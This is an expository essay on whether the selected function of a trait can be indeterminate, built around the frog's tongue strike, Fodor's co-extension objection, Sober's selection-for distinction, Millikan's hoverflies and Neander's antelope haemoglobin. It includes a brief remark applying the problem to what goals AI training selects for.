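# Indeterminacy of What a Trait Was Selected to Do

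## Selected functions and the frog's tongue strike

Biologists often say what a part of the body is for. The heart is for pumping blood, and the pineal gland, a small gland in the brain, is for secreting melatonin. Philosophers of biology have tried to explain what makes such statements true without assuming that anyone designed the organism. Their dominant answer is that a trait is for whatever effect traits of its type had in ancestors that caused natural selection to favour them. This effect is called the trait's selected function.

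One history of selection can seem to fit several descriptions of a function. A frog shoots out its tongue and swallows a fly. Its ancestors did the same, and the ones that did it well left more offspring. Selection could plausibly have favoured the strike for catching flies, for catching small dark moving things, or for bringing in food. When the frog catches an ordinary fly, the strike succeeds under all three descriptions, but they differ on what counts as a failure. If no fact makes one of them the correct description, the function of the strike is indeterminate. Philosophers have argued over the case since about 1990, mostly because a popular theory of how brain states come to be about things depends on the answer. If training is enough like natural selection to give an AI system functions, the same problem arises about which goal the training selected it to pursue.

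### Functions and malfunctions

In *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), the philosopher Karen Neander defended the view that a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) reproduces her formula. Roughly, the function of an item in an organism is to do whatever earlier items of the same type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the genotype behind the item. (Inclusive fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting the copies that relatives pass on with its help.) Neander wrote "a/the proper function", so the formula does not imply that every trait has exactly one.

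Hearts have always both pumped blood and made a thumping noise. On this formula, only the pumping is a function, because it kept ancestors alive and so caused the genes for building hearts to spread, while the thump contributed nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that two effects can occur together in every generation even though only one of them made a difference to selection.

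Selection once favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors because they enabled flight, but nobody thinks that flippers are for flying. Some defenders of the historical view therefore count only recent selection when they determine a trait's function. This includes selection that maintains a useful trait by removing harmful mutations.

The formula refers to what earlier items did, so a present item can have a function it cannot perform. A heart that has stopped pumping still has the function of pumping, which is why a doctor can call it a failing heart. On the most popular rival theory, which goes back to Robert Cummins, a part's function is its contribution to what the whole system does. Critics reply that a part unable to make that contribution would then have no function to fail at. Some opponents of the historical view accept this and say that biology can do without the notion of malfunction;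 others say that an abnormal part is merely a statistically unusual one. Neander held that biology needs a notion of function that distinguishes proper working from failure, and that only a historical notion can do this.

Philosophers call such a notion "normative", which can mislead because the notion implies nothing about what anyone ought to do. A heart malfunctions, in this sense, when it does not do what made hearts spread. On this approach, a frog likewise makes an "error" when it departs from what worked in the past.

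### What the frog's eye responds to

The biology behind the example comes largely from *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), in which Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded the activity of visual nerve fibres in the leopard frog, *Rana pipiens*. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, misdates the paper to 1940. The experimenters laid the frog on a cork platform under a moist cloth, a position in which it keeps still, and set a grey aluminium hemisphere, 14 inches across, in front of its eye. Magnets held small objects to the inner surface, and the experimenters moved them with a larger magnet outside. An electrode picked up the firing of fibres in the optic nerve, or of their endings in the tectum, the visual centre of the frog's brain.

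The team found four main kinds of fibre, which respond to sharp edges, to small convex dark shapes, to moving edges and to dimming light. The philosophers' example uses the fibres for convex shapes. Such a fibre fires when a small dark object, about three degrees of the visual field or less, moves into the area the fibre covers. It responds to the corner of a large dark square, but not to the square's straight edge or to a change in the overall lighting. In one test the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's-eye view, in front of the eye and recorded no response. The fibre responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but the response disappeared when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together.

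Lettvin and colleagues described the frog's vision in more than one way, and their descriptions differ in much the same way as the sides in the later dispute. Their technical name for these fibres, "convexity detectors", refers to a feature of the stimulus, but they admitted they had been tempted to call them "bug perceivers". Elsewhere in the paper, they wrote that the purpose of a frog's vision is to get it food and let it evade predators.

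"What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" does not measure the strike, since the frogs in its experiments could not move. It reports as background that a frog will leap at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, that dangled meat or any small moving object will fool it, and that it will starve among food that keeps still. The usual philosophical account links the nerve recordings to this feeding behaviour through a single inner state. The visual system produces the state when something small, dark and moving goes by, and a set of motor mechanisms, called the prey-catching system, responds by firing the tongue. In real frogs, all four kinds of fibre run to the tectum and end there in four stacked maps of the visual field, and the cells recorded deeper down behaved quite unlike any of the fibres. So the activity of a convexity detector does not itself trigger the strike,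 and "the state that triggers the strike" is a simplification, though it is a fair guess that something in the frog plays that part.

Philosophers also simplify the prey by calling it a "fly". Frogs eat worms as well as insects, according to Lettvin and colleagues. Some arguments rest on the further assumption that all flies near the frog are small, dark and moving, and that all small, dark, moving things near it are flies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this assumption unrealistic.

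### The pellet

Suppose somebody flicks a small, dark lead pellet past a healthy frog, and the frog strikes and swallows it. Whether anything has gone wrong depends on what the strike is for. The strike has failed if it is for catching flies or for catching food. Swallowing a small dark worm would distinguish these two descriptions, because a worm is food but not a fly.

| If the function of the strike is to catch | Swallowing the pellet is | Swallowing the worm is |
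|---|---|---|
| small dark moving things | a success | a success |
| flies | a failure | a failure |
| food | a failure | a success |

If the tongue strike was selected to catch flies in the strict sense, insects of the order Diptera, then a frog that eats a worm has failed. It is hard to see why this should count as a failure if worms nourished ancestral frogs as well as flies did. "Fly" works better as shorthand for the kinds of animal that frogs eat. The main dispute is then between descriptions near the stimulus, which Neander calls low, and descriptions near the benefit, which she calls high. In her ordering, the frog does the lower thing in order to do the higher one.

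Selection history rules out some descriptions of what the tongue strike is for. Pellets can set off the strike as reliably as flies do, but nobody proposes that the strike is for catching pellets. Bergman points out that even if ancestral frogs met pellets, catching them presumably did nothing to help the line persist. The difficulty is that selection history doesn't rule out several other descriptions.

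Frogs with certain kinds of brain damage will snap at an experimenter's hand or at their own limbs. All three descriptions count this as a failure, and the damage explains it. By contrast, every part of the frog that swallows the pellet does what the same part did in its ancestors. If the strike is for getting food, this frog has failed without anything in it being broken. If the strike is for catching small dark moving things, the frog has done what it should and was only unlucky that the thing it caught was a pellet.

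### Why the argument is about representation

Most of this literature concerns the state in the frog's brain that triggers the tongue strike, and what that state represents. The content of a state is what it represents, and so the condition under which it is correct. For example, a belief that today is sunny is correct if today is sunny. A state that can be correct can also be incorrect, and many philosophers think a state must be able to misrepresent in order to represent anything at all.

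The simple proposal that a state represents whatever causes it cannot account for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. If her belief represents whatever causes beliefs of that type, its content is "a cat or a small fox", and she has made no mistake. Every other apparent error would also count as correct, because the content would widen to include whatever caused it.

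Replacing causes with statistical correlation does not help much. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the idea of representation. It describes a person in prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes, who reaches left for things on the right. The person's visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so information alone gives no ground for calling them wrong. Information also doesn't give a state one definite content. A cell in the visual cortex that fires where a bright patch meets a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of texture. If carrying information is what counts, the cell plausibly represents all three.

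Functions seem to supply the missing standard. Teleosemantic theories derive content from functions, and *The dilemma of ahistorical teleosemantics* (2023) reports that the overwhelming majority of their defenders ground those functions in history. Suppose that the frog's state helped its ancestors because it occurred when food was in reach, and that this history gives it the content "there is food here". The state is then false when a pellet triggers it, even if the pellet would trigger it again tomorrow. A state can misrepresent in the same way that a trait can malfunction, by failing to meet a standard set by its history.

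But if nothing in the history that fixes the state's content favours "food" over "small dark moving thing", and the theory adds nothing further, then the state has no definite content, and there is no fact about whether the pellet fooled the frog. Jerry Fodor pressed this objection in 1990, arguing that selection cannot distinguish between properties that always occur together. The problem is more serious for a theory meant to explain what states are about than for physiology, which can accept two descriptions of what an organ does. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* says the problem has played a leading part in spreading the suspicion that the project is doomed.

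The function of the strike is different from the content of the state that triggers it, though people easily confuse them. The function is something the strike does, while the content is a condition on the world. Bergman notes that history can require a signal to occur only when a certain condition holds, and that this requirement is arguably not a function of the signal, since it is not something the signal does. The strike can also fail when the state is correct on every reading of its content, as when a fly darts away after the tongue has left the mouth. It is therefore consistent to hold that the strike is for getting food while the state represents only something small, dark and moving. Anyone who infers the content from the function, or the reverse, needs a further premise about how functions fix contents, and theories differ on what that premise is.

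### No fact, or no evidence

Functional indeterminacy is easy to confuse with ignorance, because nobody has a full record of how frogs evolved. We may not know whether the ancestors of leopard frogs lived mainly on flies or mainly on worms, but there is a fact of the matter, and better evidence about ancient diets might reveal it. Functional indeterminacy would remain however much evidence we had. Suppose we had a film of every strike by every ancestral frog, with a note of what each strike caught, how it affected the frog's reproduction and what caused what. Our earlier uncertainty was ignorance if this record, properly understood, makes one description of the function correct. If two descriptions fit the record equally well and nothing else favours either, the function is indeterminate, and there is no further fact to discover about which description is correct.

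Disagreement among philosophers does not by itself show whether the question about the frog has an answer, since people also disagree for decades about questions that do. Bergman observes that the main theorists cannot agree even on which answer a successful theory should give, and he may be right that the best explanation is that there is no answer.

Two true descriptions are not enough for indeterminacy either. "Moves blood around the body" and "circulates blood" are both true of the heart, and no heart could do one and fail at the other. The descriptions of the frog's strike are rivals because a pellet can satisfy one and not another. It is hardest to tell whether the film could ever show which description is right if no ancestral frog ever met a pellet or anything like one, because then every small dark moving thing those frogs swallowed was also food.

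## Properties that always occurred together

Jerry Fodor based his objection on a habitat where being a fly and being small, dark and moving were co-extensive, meaning that exactly the same things had both properties. He asked whether selection can favour a trait for its connection with one property when the other was always present too.

### Fodor's argument

His argument of 1990 depends on a principle about benefit, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Suppose an organism gains by doing something when a certain feature is present, and a second feature reliably goes with the first. Then the organism gains just as much by doing it when the second feature is present. For the frog, the reasoning goes like this:

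1. In the ancestral habitat, the flies and the small dark moving things were the same things.
2. A frog that snapped at every fly therefore snapped at every small dark moving thing, and swallowed the same meals.
3. So snapping at small dark moving things was exactly as adaptive as snapping at flies.
4. If a behaviour is equally adaptive under two descriptions, selection favoured it for what the one describes as much as for what the other describes.
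5. The function of a trait is whatever selection favoured it for, so the frog's history supports "catching flies" and "catching small dark moving things" equally.

In *Against Darwinism*, a later paper that retells the story, Fodor illustrates the third step by comparing two frogs. One snaps at flies and the other at black dots, but both make the same snaps and catch the same number of flies.

Fodor accepts that there can be two descriptions of what a frog does. He objects that if history supports both, we are free to pick either, and what the state in the frog's brain represents will depend on which we pick. Teleosemantics was meant to explain content by facts that hold whether or not anyone interprets the frog, so it fails in that aim if content varies with the interpreter's choice.

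A tally from the imaginary film of every ancestral strike would list what each frog swallowed and how many offspring it left. The tally for flies would match the tally for small dark moving things in every entry. The film also came with a record of what caused what, but the 1990 argument does not use that record.

### The sorting toy

The standard reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Kim Sterelny (1990) and Ruth Millikan (1991), uses a distinction that the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober drew in 1984 between selection *of* something and selection *for* something. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga 2011) describes the child's toy that Sober used to explain it. Two perforated layers divide a cylinder into three levels, and the holes in the upper layer are bigger than those in the lower one. A child drops in small red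 balls, medium-sized blue balls and large yellow balls, and shakes the toy. The yellow balls stay at the top, the blue balls stop in the middle, and the red balls fall to the bottom.

Every ball at the bottom is both small and red. Because the small balls are the red balls, there has been selection of both. But they reached the bottom because they were small, so there has been selection only for smallness. Sober tests this with two counterfactuals. If a ball had been red but not small, it would not have reached the bottom, but if it had been small but not red, it still would have.

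Biological cases work in the same way. A polar bear's coat is warm, and a coat that warm is also heavy. Selection would have favoured a warm coat even if it were light, but would not have favoured a heavy coat that wasn't warm. So the coat is for warmth, even though polar bears' warm coats have always been heavy.

Every red ball in the toy is small, and every small ball is red. The red balls therefore did exactly as well as the small ones, though their colour had nothing to do with it. This refutes the fourth premise of Fodor's argument, which infers that two properties are "equally what selection favoured the trait for" from their being "equally adaptive". The first three premises can stand, because they concern how often the frogs snapped and how well they ate, and such figures are always the same for two properties that never occur apart. What selection favours a trait for depends on which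 property produced the figures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have mostly accepted this point.

Shapiro (1992) replied differently in *Darwin and Disjunction*. He argued that we cannot freely swap co-extensive terms when we say what a state was selected to represent, because the state looks like the solution to an evolutionary problem only under certain descriptions. Foraging theory, the branch of evolutionary biology that studies how animals search for and choose food, could not state its generalisations without such descriptions. If Shapiro is right, biologists do distinguish between co-extensive properties and have good reason to. But a reply that begins with descriptions is open to Fodor's complaint that we choose the descriptions. The causal reply avoids this complaint because the width of the holes does not depend on how anyone describes the balls.

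For the frog, the causal reply rules out only some candidates. It rules out "flies" in the strict sense, because belonging to the order Diptera did no more to nourish a frog than redness does to bring a ball to the bottom. But the small dark moving look of the prey set off the tongue, and the nutrients kept the frog alive, so both made a difference. Artiga points out that the frog differs from the toy in this respect. The small balls would still end up at the bottom if they were painted green, but if flies had not looked like small dark moving things, or had not been food, frogs would probably have died out or at least evolved quite a different way of hunting. Many philosophers have tried to choose between the two properties with the target-of-selection argument, which asks what selection would have favoured if they had not occurred together, but Sober's test was made to separate a property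 that had an effect from one that had none.

So co-occurrence does not make the function of the strike indeterminate, and Fodor's 1990 argument fails. If the function is indeterminate between "small dark moving thing" and "food", the reason is something else.

### Properties that cannot come apart

By 1996 Fodor was still pressing the objection, now with pairs of properties that occur together everywhere, not just in one habitat. A closed flat figure with straight sides is triangular if it has three angles and trilateral if it has three sides, and no figure could be one without being the other. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy swaps the two definitions.) His other pair is having a heart and having a kidney. Fodor assumes that a law of nature, though not logic, guarantees that any creature with one has the other. We can think of a creature as having a heart without thinking of it as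 having a kidney, and Fodor claims that no history of selection is fine-grained enough to account for the difference between the two thoughts.

The usual answer is a dilemma about causal powers, which are the effects a property enables things to produce. Either two co-extensive properties have the same causal powers or they do not.

Suppose that being triangular and being trilateral give things the same causal powers. On one respectable view, properties with the same causal powers are the same property. Being triangular and being trilateral would then be a single property with two names, and a state that represented one would automatically represent the other. The thought that something is triangular would still differ from the thought that it is trilateral. The two thoughts might use different mental words for the same property, or they might have different parts, with one built from the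 concept of an angle and the other from the concept of a side.

Suppose instead that the causal powers differ, as they do with hearts and kidneys. A predator might find its prey in the dark by listening for heartbeats. All of its prey also have kidneys, but the kidneys make no sound that the predator can hear. Selection could favour the predator's hearing for picking up hearts but not for picking up kidneys, which its ancestors could not do.

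As Artiga describes it, Sober's test is a way of finding the cause, and the cause exists whether or not we can run the test. The test requires us to imagine a heart without a kidney, so it may be unclear how to apply it if a law of nature guarantees that nothing has the first without the second. But in the predator's case, we can still trace the sound from the beating heart to the ear, and the kidney plays no part in that process.

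It isn't obvious that triangles belong on the first side of the dilemma. Sober argued in 1982 that even logically equivalent predicates can pick out different properties. Suppose an insect's visual system identifies three-cornered seeds by counting their corners. Corners and sides can have different effects on an eye, as they do on the frog's convexity detectors. It is natural to say that the insect responds to the seeds as three-cornered, and that their having three sides doesn't affect its response.

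Whichever view is right, the functions are the same in practice. No seed could have three corners and four sides, so an insect that succeeds under one description also succeeds under the other, and it makes the same mistakes under both. No object could fit one description but not the other, as the lead pellet did for the frog. Fodor's triangles therefore give no reason to call a trait's function indeterminate, though they are a problem for a theory of what people are thinking, and a theory meant to explain all of thought by selection does need to account for them.

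Artiga discusses a pair of properties where one can occur without the other, but not the reverse. Suppose we replace the holes in the toy with a sensor that lets a ball through only if it reflects red light. The balls at the bottom are there because they are red, and also because of their colour, as opposed to their size. Sober's test requires comparing them with a ball of another colour, which would have stayed at the top, and with a ball that is red but has no colour. The second ball is impossible, so the test cannot decide between the two properties. This is the right result, because being red is one way of being coloured, and both statements about the toy are true.

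### Whether natural selection can select for anything

Fodor eventually concluded that evolutionary theory was at fault. He argued this in *Against Darwinism* and then in the book *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), written with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. If he was right, the causal reply fails, because it relies on a distinction that nobody who believes in natural selection is entitled to make.

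He starts from a logical difference between "selection" and "selection for". If the flies in a neighbourhood are also the only black dots there, then a process that selects creatures that catch flies also selects creatures that catch black dots. Swapping terms that pick out the same things keeps a statement about selection true, but it can make a statement about "selection for" false. A mechanism that selection favoured for catching flies need not be one that it favoured for catching black dots. Philosophers call contexts where such a swap can fail "intensional". Belief is a familiar example, because someone can believe that Venus is the morning star without believing that it is the evening star, even though they are the same planet.

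Fodor then asks what could make a claim about "selection for" true. The claim that selection favoured frogs for snapping at flies implies that it would not have favoured them in a similar world where most of the black dots were airgun pellets. He considers two things that might settle what would have happened there. One is a mind that does the selecting. Suppose Granny breeds zinnias to sell at the market, and the zinnias that fetch the best price happen to have elaborate roots. She is still selecting for price, because that is what she has in mind, and she would breed rootless zinnias if they sold better. Natural selection has no mind, and Fodor is scornful of talk about Mother Nature or selfish genes that suggests otherwise.

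The other possibility is a set of laws about which traits spread. If it were a law that fly-snappers leave more offspring than creatures that snap at dots, the law would cover the imaginary pellets too. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini deny that there are such laws, since whether a trait is useful depends on the rest of the animal and on where it lives. A thick coat that helps in one climate can kill in another. They think we can only do natural history, explaining after the event why a particular population changed as it did, without a general theory of why traits spread.

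Sober replied to Fodor in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008) and to the book in *Natural Selection, Causation, and Laws* (2010). The philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher also criticized the book in 2010. These replies defend the causal understanding of "selection for". Two traits can be perfectly correlated in a population while only one of them helps its bearers to survive, and no mind is needed to establish that fact. The toy also sorts its balls without a mind. There is no law that small things end up underneath, either, since the small balls might well finish on top if the child blew air up through the cylinder. In the toy as it is, with its holes and its shaking, a ball reaches the bottom because it is small, not because it is red. Fodor's two options left out this ordinary case, in which one particular thing causes another.

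Fodor also argues that teleosemantics is circular. It tries to explain how states can be about things by appealing to "selection for", which is itself intensional, and he does not think that intentionality can explain itself. But "because" is also intensional in the relevant way. "The ball fell through because it was small" is true, but it becomes false if we replace "small" with "red", even though the same balls are small and red. This doesn't imply that the ball or the hole is thinking about anything. So "selection for" shares this feature with everyday causal explanation as well as with belief, and a theory can use it without assuming any minds.

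Even if Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini are right that there is no general theory of which traits win, traits can still have selected functions. To attribute a selected function is to make a historical claim about one lineage, such as that hearts spread because they pumped, and their argument doesn't rule out claims of that kind. It does show how hard it can be to know which of two correlated traits was selected for. Biologists may need experiments to find out, and these may be impossible if the lineage is extinct. The trait would still have a function, even though we wouldn't know what it was.

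### The hoverfly's turn

In the pairs so far, both properties were real features of things that ancestors dealt with. We can also invent a description that agrees with the ordinary one about everything that has happened but differs from it about something that hasn't. Saul Kripke made this problem famous in 1982, in a book about Wittgenstein. We would expect someone who has only added numbers smaller than 57 to answer 125 when asked for 68 plus 57. But we can define "quus" as an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. Everything the person has done so far fits quus as well as it fits plus, so it is hard to say what makes it true that the person meant plus. Appealing to how the person is disposed to answer does not help much, since people are disposed to make mistakes, and some numbers are too large for anyone to add.

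Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, answers that evolutionary history can make one rule the right one. Her first example is the male hoverfly, which spends much of the day hovering in one place with its flight muscles warm, ready to chase any passing female. Collett and Land (1978), the biologists whose study she uses, found that males also chase pebbles, distant birds and midges. But the male sets its course precisely. It turns away from the target, rather than towards it, and accelerates in a straight line that would intercept the target if it were a female.

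He can do this without measuring how far off she is, because females are very much alike. They are all about the same size, so he first notices each of them at about the same distance, some 0.7 metres. They cruise at about 8 metres per second, and he always accelerates at about 30 to 35 metres per second squared. With those quantities fixed, the turn he needs depends only on where her image falls on his retina and how fast it is moving across it:

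turn = angle of the image − (angular velocity of the image ÷ 10) ± 180°

The angle is in degrees from the centre of his view, the velocity is in degrees per second, and the sign of each shows its direction. If a female flies straight at him, her image stays still at the centre of his view, so by the formula he turns to face the opposite way and gathers speed along her line of flight.

In Millikan's example, the image is at 60° and moving at 100° per second. Subtracting a tenth of the speed gives 60 − 10 = 50, and subtracting 180 gives −130. The male hoverfly therefore turns 130°, and the minus sign means he turns away from the side where the image is. (Adding 180 instead gives 230°, a longer turn that leaves him facing the same direction.) According to Collett and Land, he makes this turn whether the thing in front of him is a female, another male, a dried pea or a flying block of wood.

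The hoverfly has an inherited mechanism that makes him turn according to the formula, though the formula surely isn't written anywhere inside him. Such mechanisms spread because turning that way brought males and females together. For Millikan, this makes following the rule one of the hoverfly's "biological purposes". In the vocabulary of selected functions, it is a function of the turning mechanism. The rule therefore sets a standard that an individual can fail to meet. It still applies to a blind male, who has no tendency to obey it, just as pumping is still the function of a stopped heart. If a gust of wind blows a male round to the correct angle, he has matched the rule by accident, and his mechanism has not performed its function.

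### Turns that no hoverfly has made

Suppose that in the history of the species, no female ever approached at an angle that made her image cross a male's retina clockwise at between 500° and 510° per second. Millikan invents a rule, which she calls the "quoverfly" rule, that has the male stay where he is at speeds in that range and make the ordinary turn at every other speed.

Every past successful chase fits both rules, but the rules give different results for the first female whose image moves at 505° per second. Suppose her image is at 60°, counting clockwise as positive. The ordinary rule gives 60 − 50.5 − 180 = −170.5, a counterclockwise turn of 170.5°, while under the invented rule any turn is a mistake. The invented rule can be as bizarre as we like. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes on the paper include a version in which the hoverfly is supposed to destroy itself if the speed falls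 in a small range that never came up.

Millikan argues that selection favoured the mechanism for following the ordinary rule, since following the invented rule was not what caused the males to catch females. We can delete the invented rule's exception for the gap and explain every past chase just as well. She compares the exception to the colour of a coat. A red coat lined with fur keeps me warm because it is lined with fur, not because it is lined with fur and red. This is the same causal reply that was made to Fodor, applied to an invented exception instead of a property that had no effect.

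On this view, history can set a standard for situations that never arose. Millikan says that a male hoverfly whose retina shows an image at 60° moving at 100° per second has the purpose of turning 130°, even if no hoverfly before him was ever in exactly that situation. Learning can produce still more unusual purposes. A rat that falls ill soon after eating will from then on avoid anything that tastes the same. If the last thing it ate was soap, this general rule and the rat's own experience give it the purpose of avoiding what tastes like soap, although perhaps no other rat ever had that purpose. It has this purpose even if the soap was harmless and an infection made it ill.

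Her argument assumes, as she acknowledges, that the exception really is an addition to the ordinary rule. Whether it looks like one depends on our vocabulary. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to raise this kind of problem. Roughly, a thing is grue if people examine it before some chosen date and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. People who had grown up with "grue" and a matching word for the opposite combination would have to mention a date to define "green". We can do the same for the hoverfly. Let "quurn" mean doing whatever the quoverfly rule requires. The invented rule is then simply "quurn", and the ordinary rule is the one with a clause that could be deleted: "quurn, except between 500° and 510° per second, when you must turn by the formula".

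Millikan answers that some properties are natural and others are artificial constructions, whatever words we have for them. She does not argue for this, and says that defending common-sense ontology is a separate project. The assumption seems reasonable, because all causal explanation needs it. An engineer who says that friction slows a wheel is also ignoring infinitely many contrived properties that fit the observations so far. If grue-like rules made functions indeterminate, they would also make the causes of everything else indeterminate, so they would raise no special problem about frogs or hoverflies. But Millikan's answer should not persuade someone who thinks that naturalness is only a matter of which words we happen to use, because on that view the function still depends on our description.

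Millikan's treatment of a second imaginary case is less convincing. In this case, the only turning mechanism a hoverfly's body can accommodate has a blind spot, so no normal male reacts to clockwise speeds between 500° and 510°. The quoverfly rule now fits what every normal hoverfly would do, as well as what hoverflies have done. Millikan still holds that the function is to follow the ordinary rule everywhere, because staying put in the blind spot never helped a male to breed. In her view, normal hoverflies are just not very accurate at fulfilling their purpose.

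Millikan is right that staying put is not the function, but it doesn't follow that turning is. In the first case, the ancestors had a mechanism that worked in the same way at 499° as at 511°, and would have done so at 505° if a female had come by at that speed. Saying that its function covers 505° therefore describes the mechanism that actually spread. In the second case, the mechanism that spread did nothing in that range, and no ancestor had offspring because of a turn made there. One could say that there is no historical standard for the blind spot. She would presumably treat this restriction as one more clause that we can delete. But if we delete every such clause, a male also falls short of his function when something crosses his view too fast for any hoverfly's eye to register, and that seems more like a limit of the eye than a failure to do what it is for.

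Some rivals contain no exception to delete. Collett and Land's figure of a tenth is approximate. Changing it to 0.101 changes the turn in Millikan's example from 130° to 130.1°, and it is hard to believe that any male ever lost a female by a tenth of a degree. Neither number is more natural in any sense that bears on mating. The function is indeterminate to that extent, but the vagueness is harmless because almost exactly the same turns are correct under both versions.

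A rival rule could also agree closely with the formula at every speed the ancestors met and then move steadily away from it at higher speeds. For example, the graph of one rule might be a straight line while the graph of the other bends very slightly. Neither rule is a contrivance like "grue", and the past chases support both, but they could require quite different turns for a target much faster than any female in the species' history. Millikan's argument about needless clauses gives no reason to prefer either. We could say that the function follows whichever rule the nerves carry out, or that the correct turn is the one that would catch the female, since catching females is what the turning was good for. Millikan counts both following the rule about the retina and catching a mate as purposes of the hoverfly, with the first as a means to the second.

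## One trait with a chain of useful effects

Sober's distinction gives no basis for choosing between properties that all made a difference to selection. Most useful traits raise this problem, because one benefit tends to lead to another. Karen Neander described the problem in *Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning* (1995), using an example about antelope blood.

### The antelope's blood

In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, a gene spreads through a population of antelopes because it starts a series of effects:

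1. The gene alters the shape of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood.
2. The altered haemoglobin increases the uptake of oxygen.
3. The antelopes can now move to higher ground.
4. On higher ground they find richer pasture in summer.
5. They are better fed, so they resist disease better, escape predators more vigorously and attract more mates.
6. They survive longer and leave more offspring.

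By Neander's formula, the altered haemoglobin is for whatever earlier haemoglobin of this type did that helped the antelopes' ancestors and caused selection to favour the gene. The first link in the chain is the alteration itself, but everything from the second link to the sixth fits that description. Each of these effects contributed to the gene's selection, unlike the thump of the heart, which contributed nothing to the heart's. For example, if a cliff had kept the antelopes off the higher ground, the extra oxygen would not have brought them better pasture, and the gene would not have spread in this way.

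Neander concludes that selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects, so its function is the whole complex role. That is not strange in itself, since people also turn a key to open a door to get out of the rain, and they are doing all three. But an earlier effect can occur without a later one. Suppose a drought ruins the upland pasture. An antelope's blood takes up plenty of oxygen and the animal climbs, but it goes hungry at the top. If the haemoglobin is for taking up oxygen, it has performed its function, but if it is for giving access to richer pasture, it has failed. Most people would blame the drought and say that nothing is wrong with the blood. That is probably right, but nothing in the formula favours taking up oxygen over giving access to pasture.

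Neander's antelopes are imaginary, but real ones live in similar conditions. Signore and Storz (2020) studied the Tibetan antelope, which lives at 3,600 to 5,500 metres. At the top of that range the partial pressure of oxygen is roughly half that at sea level, yet the animals can run at more than 70 kilometres per hour over distances of more than 100 kilometres. In adults, a juvenile form of haemoglobin with a higher affinity for oxygen has replaced the usual adult form. What this haemoglobin does can also be described in several ways, from binding oxygen to letting the animal run in thin air. The biologists describe a benefit to running rather than grazing, but Neander's argument requires only a trait whose benefits each led to the next.

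### Low and high descriptions of the strike

The frog's case has the same structure. Its detection mechanism responded to small dark moving things, which helped the frog catch them, which fed the frog, which helped it survive and reproduce. Neander's low-to-high ordering of what the frog's state might represent follows this chain.

The ordering of small dark moving things, flies and food extends in both directions. The pattern of light on the frog's retina and the activity of the retinal cells come below small dark moving things. Food without poison comes above food, followed by food without poison and with no predator nearby. Whatever helps a frog leave offspring is at the top.

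Bergman notes that a lower candidate can be connected to a higher one in two ways. Sometimes the lower condition makes the higher one more likely, as when small dark moving things in a pond are usually food. In other cases the higher condition guarantees the lower, since anything that is poison-free food is food. For most purposes the difference doesn't matter, because either way the frog does better by tracking the lower condition than by striking at random.

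Unlike Fodor's objection, this problem arises even if the properties are not co-extensive. Suppose the ancestral pond was full of drifting specks, which triggered the strike but did not feed the frog, and motionless insects, which would have fed the frog but did not trigger the strike. The meals that kept the lineage going still depended on both how the prey looked and the nutrients it contained.

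So even if a film of every ancestral strike showed thousands of strikes at pellets, it might not settle whether striking was selected for hitting small dark moving things or for getting food. The strikes at pellets did nothing to make striking spread, but that does not show that it was selected for getting food. When a strike did help, the prey was both food and a small dark moving thing, and the frog got the food by responding to how the prey looked.

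The 2022 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this the problem of "properties mutually implicated in selection" and describes it as more serious than Fodor's. That seems right. Fodor's problem goes away once we ask which property caused the selection, but this one arises because the answer includes several properties.

### Bacteria that follow a magnet

An earlier example raised this problem together with others. In 1986 the philosopher Fred Dretske was looking for what he called "nature's way of making a mistake", a simple natural case of misrepresentation that did not depend on a human interpreter. His candidate was a kind of ocean bacterium that cannot tolerate oxygen. It contains tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that line the cell up with the earth's magnetic field. By following the field, the bacterium swims down into sediment that is relatively free of oxygen.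 A bar magnet held nearby can lead it upwards to its death.

Dretske's theory was that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. If the magnetosomes have the function of indicating where the oxygen-free sediment is, the bar magnet has made them misrepresent. But we can just as plausibly say that their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. They did this perfectly well, and the bacterium was merely unlucky. Dretske concluded that the case was not a clear example of error. (Ruth Millikan later answered that what the rest of the cell needs settles the matter.)

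The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the example can illustrate several problems and that Dretske did not separate them. One is co-extension. If magnetic north and the way to the sediment always coincided for the bacterium's ancestors, Fodor could ask how selection could have favoured responding to one rather than the other. Another is the chain of useful effects. Lining up with the field took the cell downwards, which took it away from oxygen. Both the field and the lack of oxygen helped the lineage to survive, so the causal reply does not rule out either.

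Dretske seems to have been most concerned with the problem of distal content. A signal reaches an inner state through intermediate stages, and the state carries information about every stage as well as the source. When you see a chair across the room, light travels from the chair to your eyes and your retinal cells fire. You see the chair, not the firing, or you would not walk over and sit on it. A theory that relies on information has to explain why the state represents the distant chair and not the light. Likewise, the magnetosomes carry information about the sediment below only through the magnetic field at the cell.

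The question of which of an object's properties a state represents is easy to confuse with the problem of the chain, but they are different. In the frog's case, the fly's nutrients and its small, dark, moving appearance belong to the same insect, at the same distance from the eye. Even if we knew for certain that the frog's state represents something about the object in front of it, and nothing about light or retinas, we could still ask whether it represents the object's appearance or its food value.

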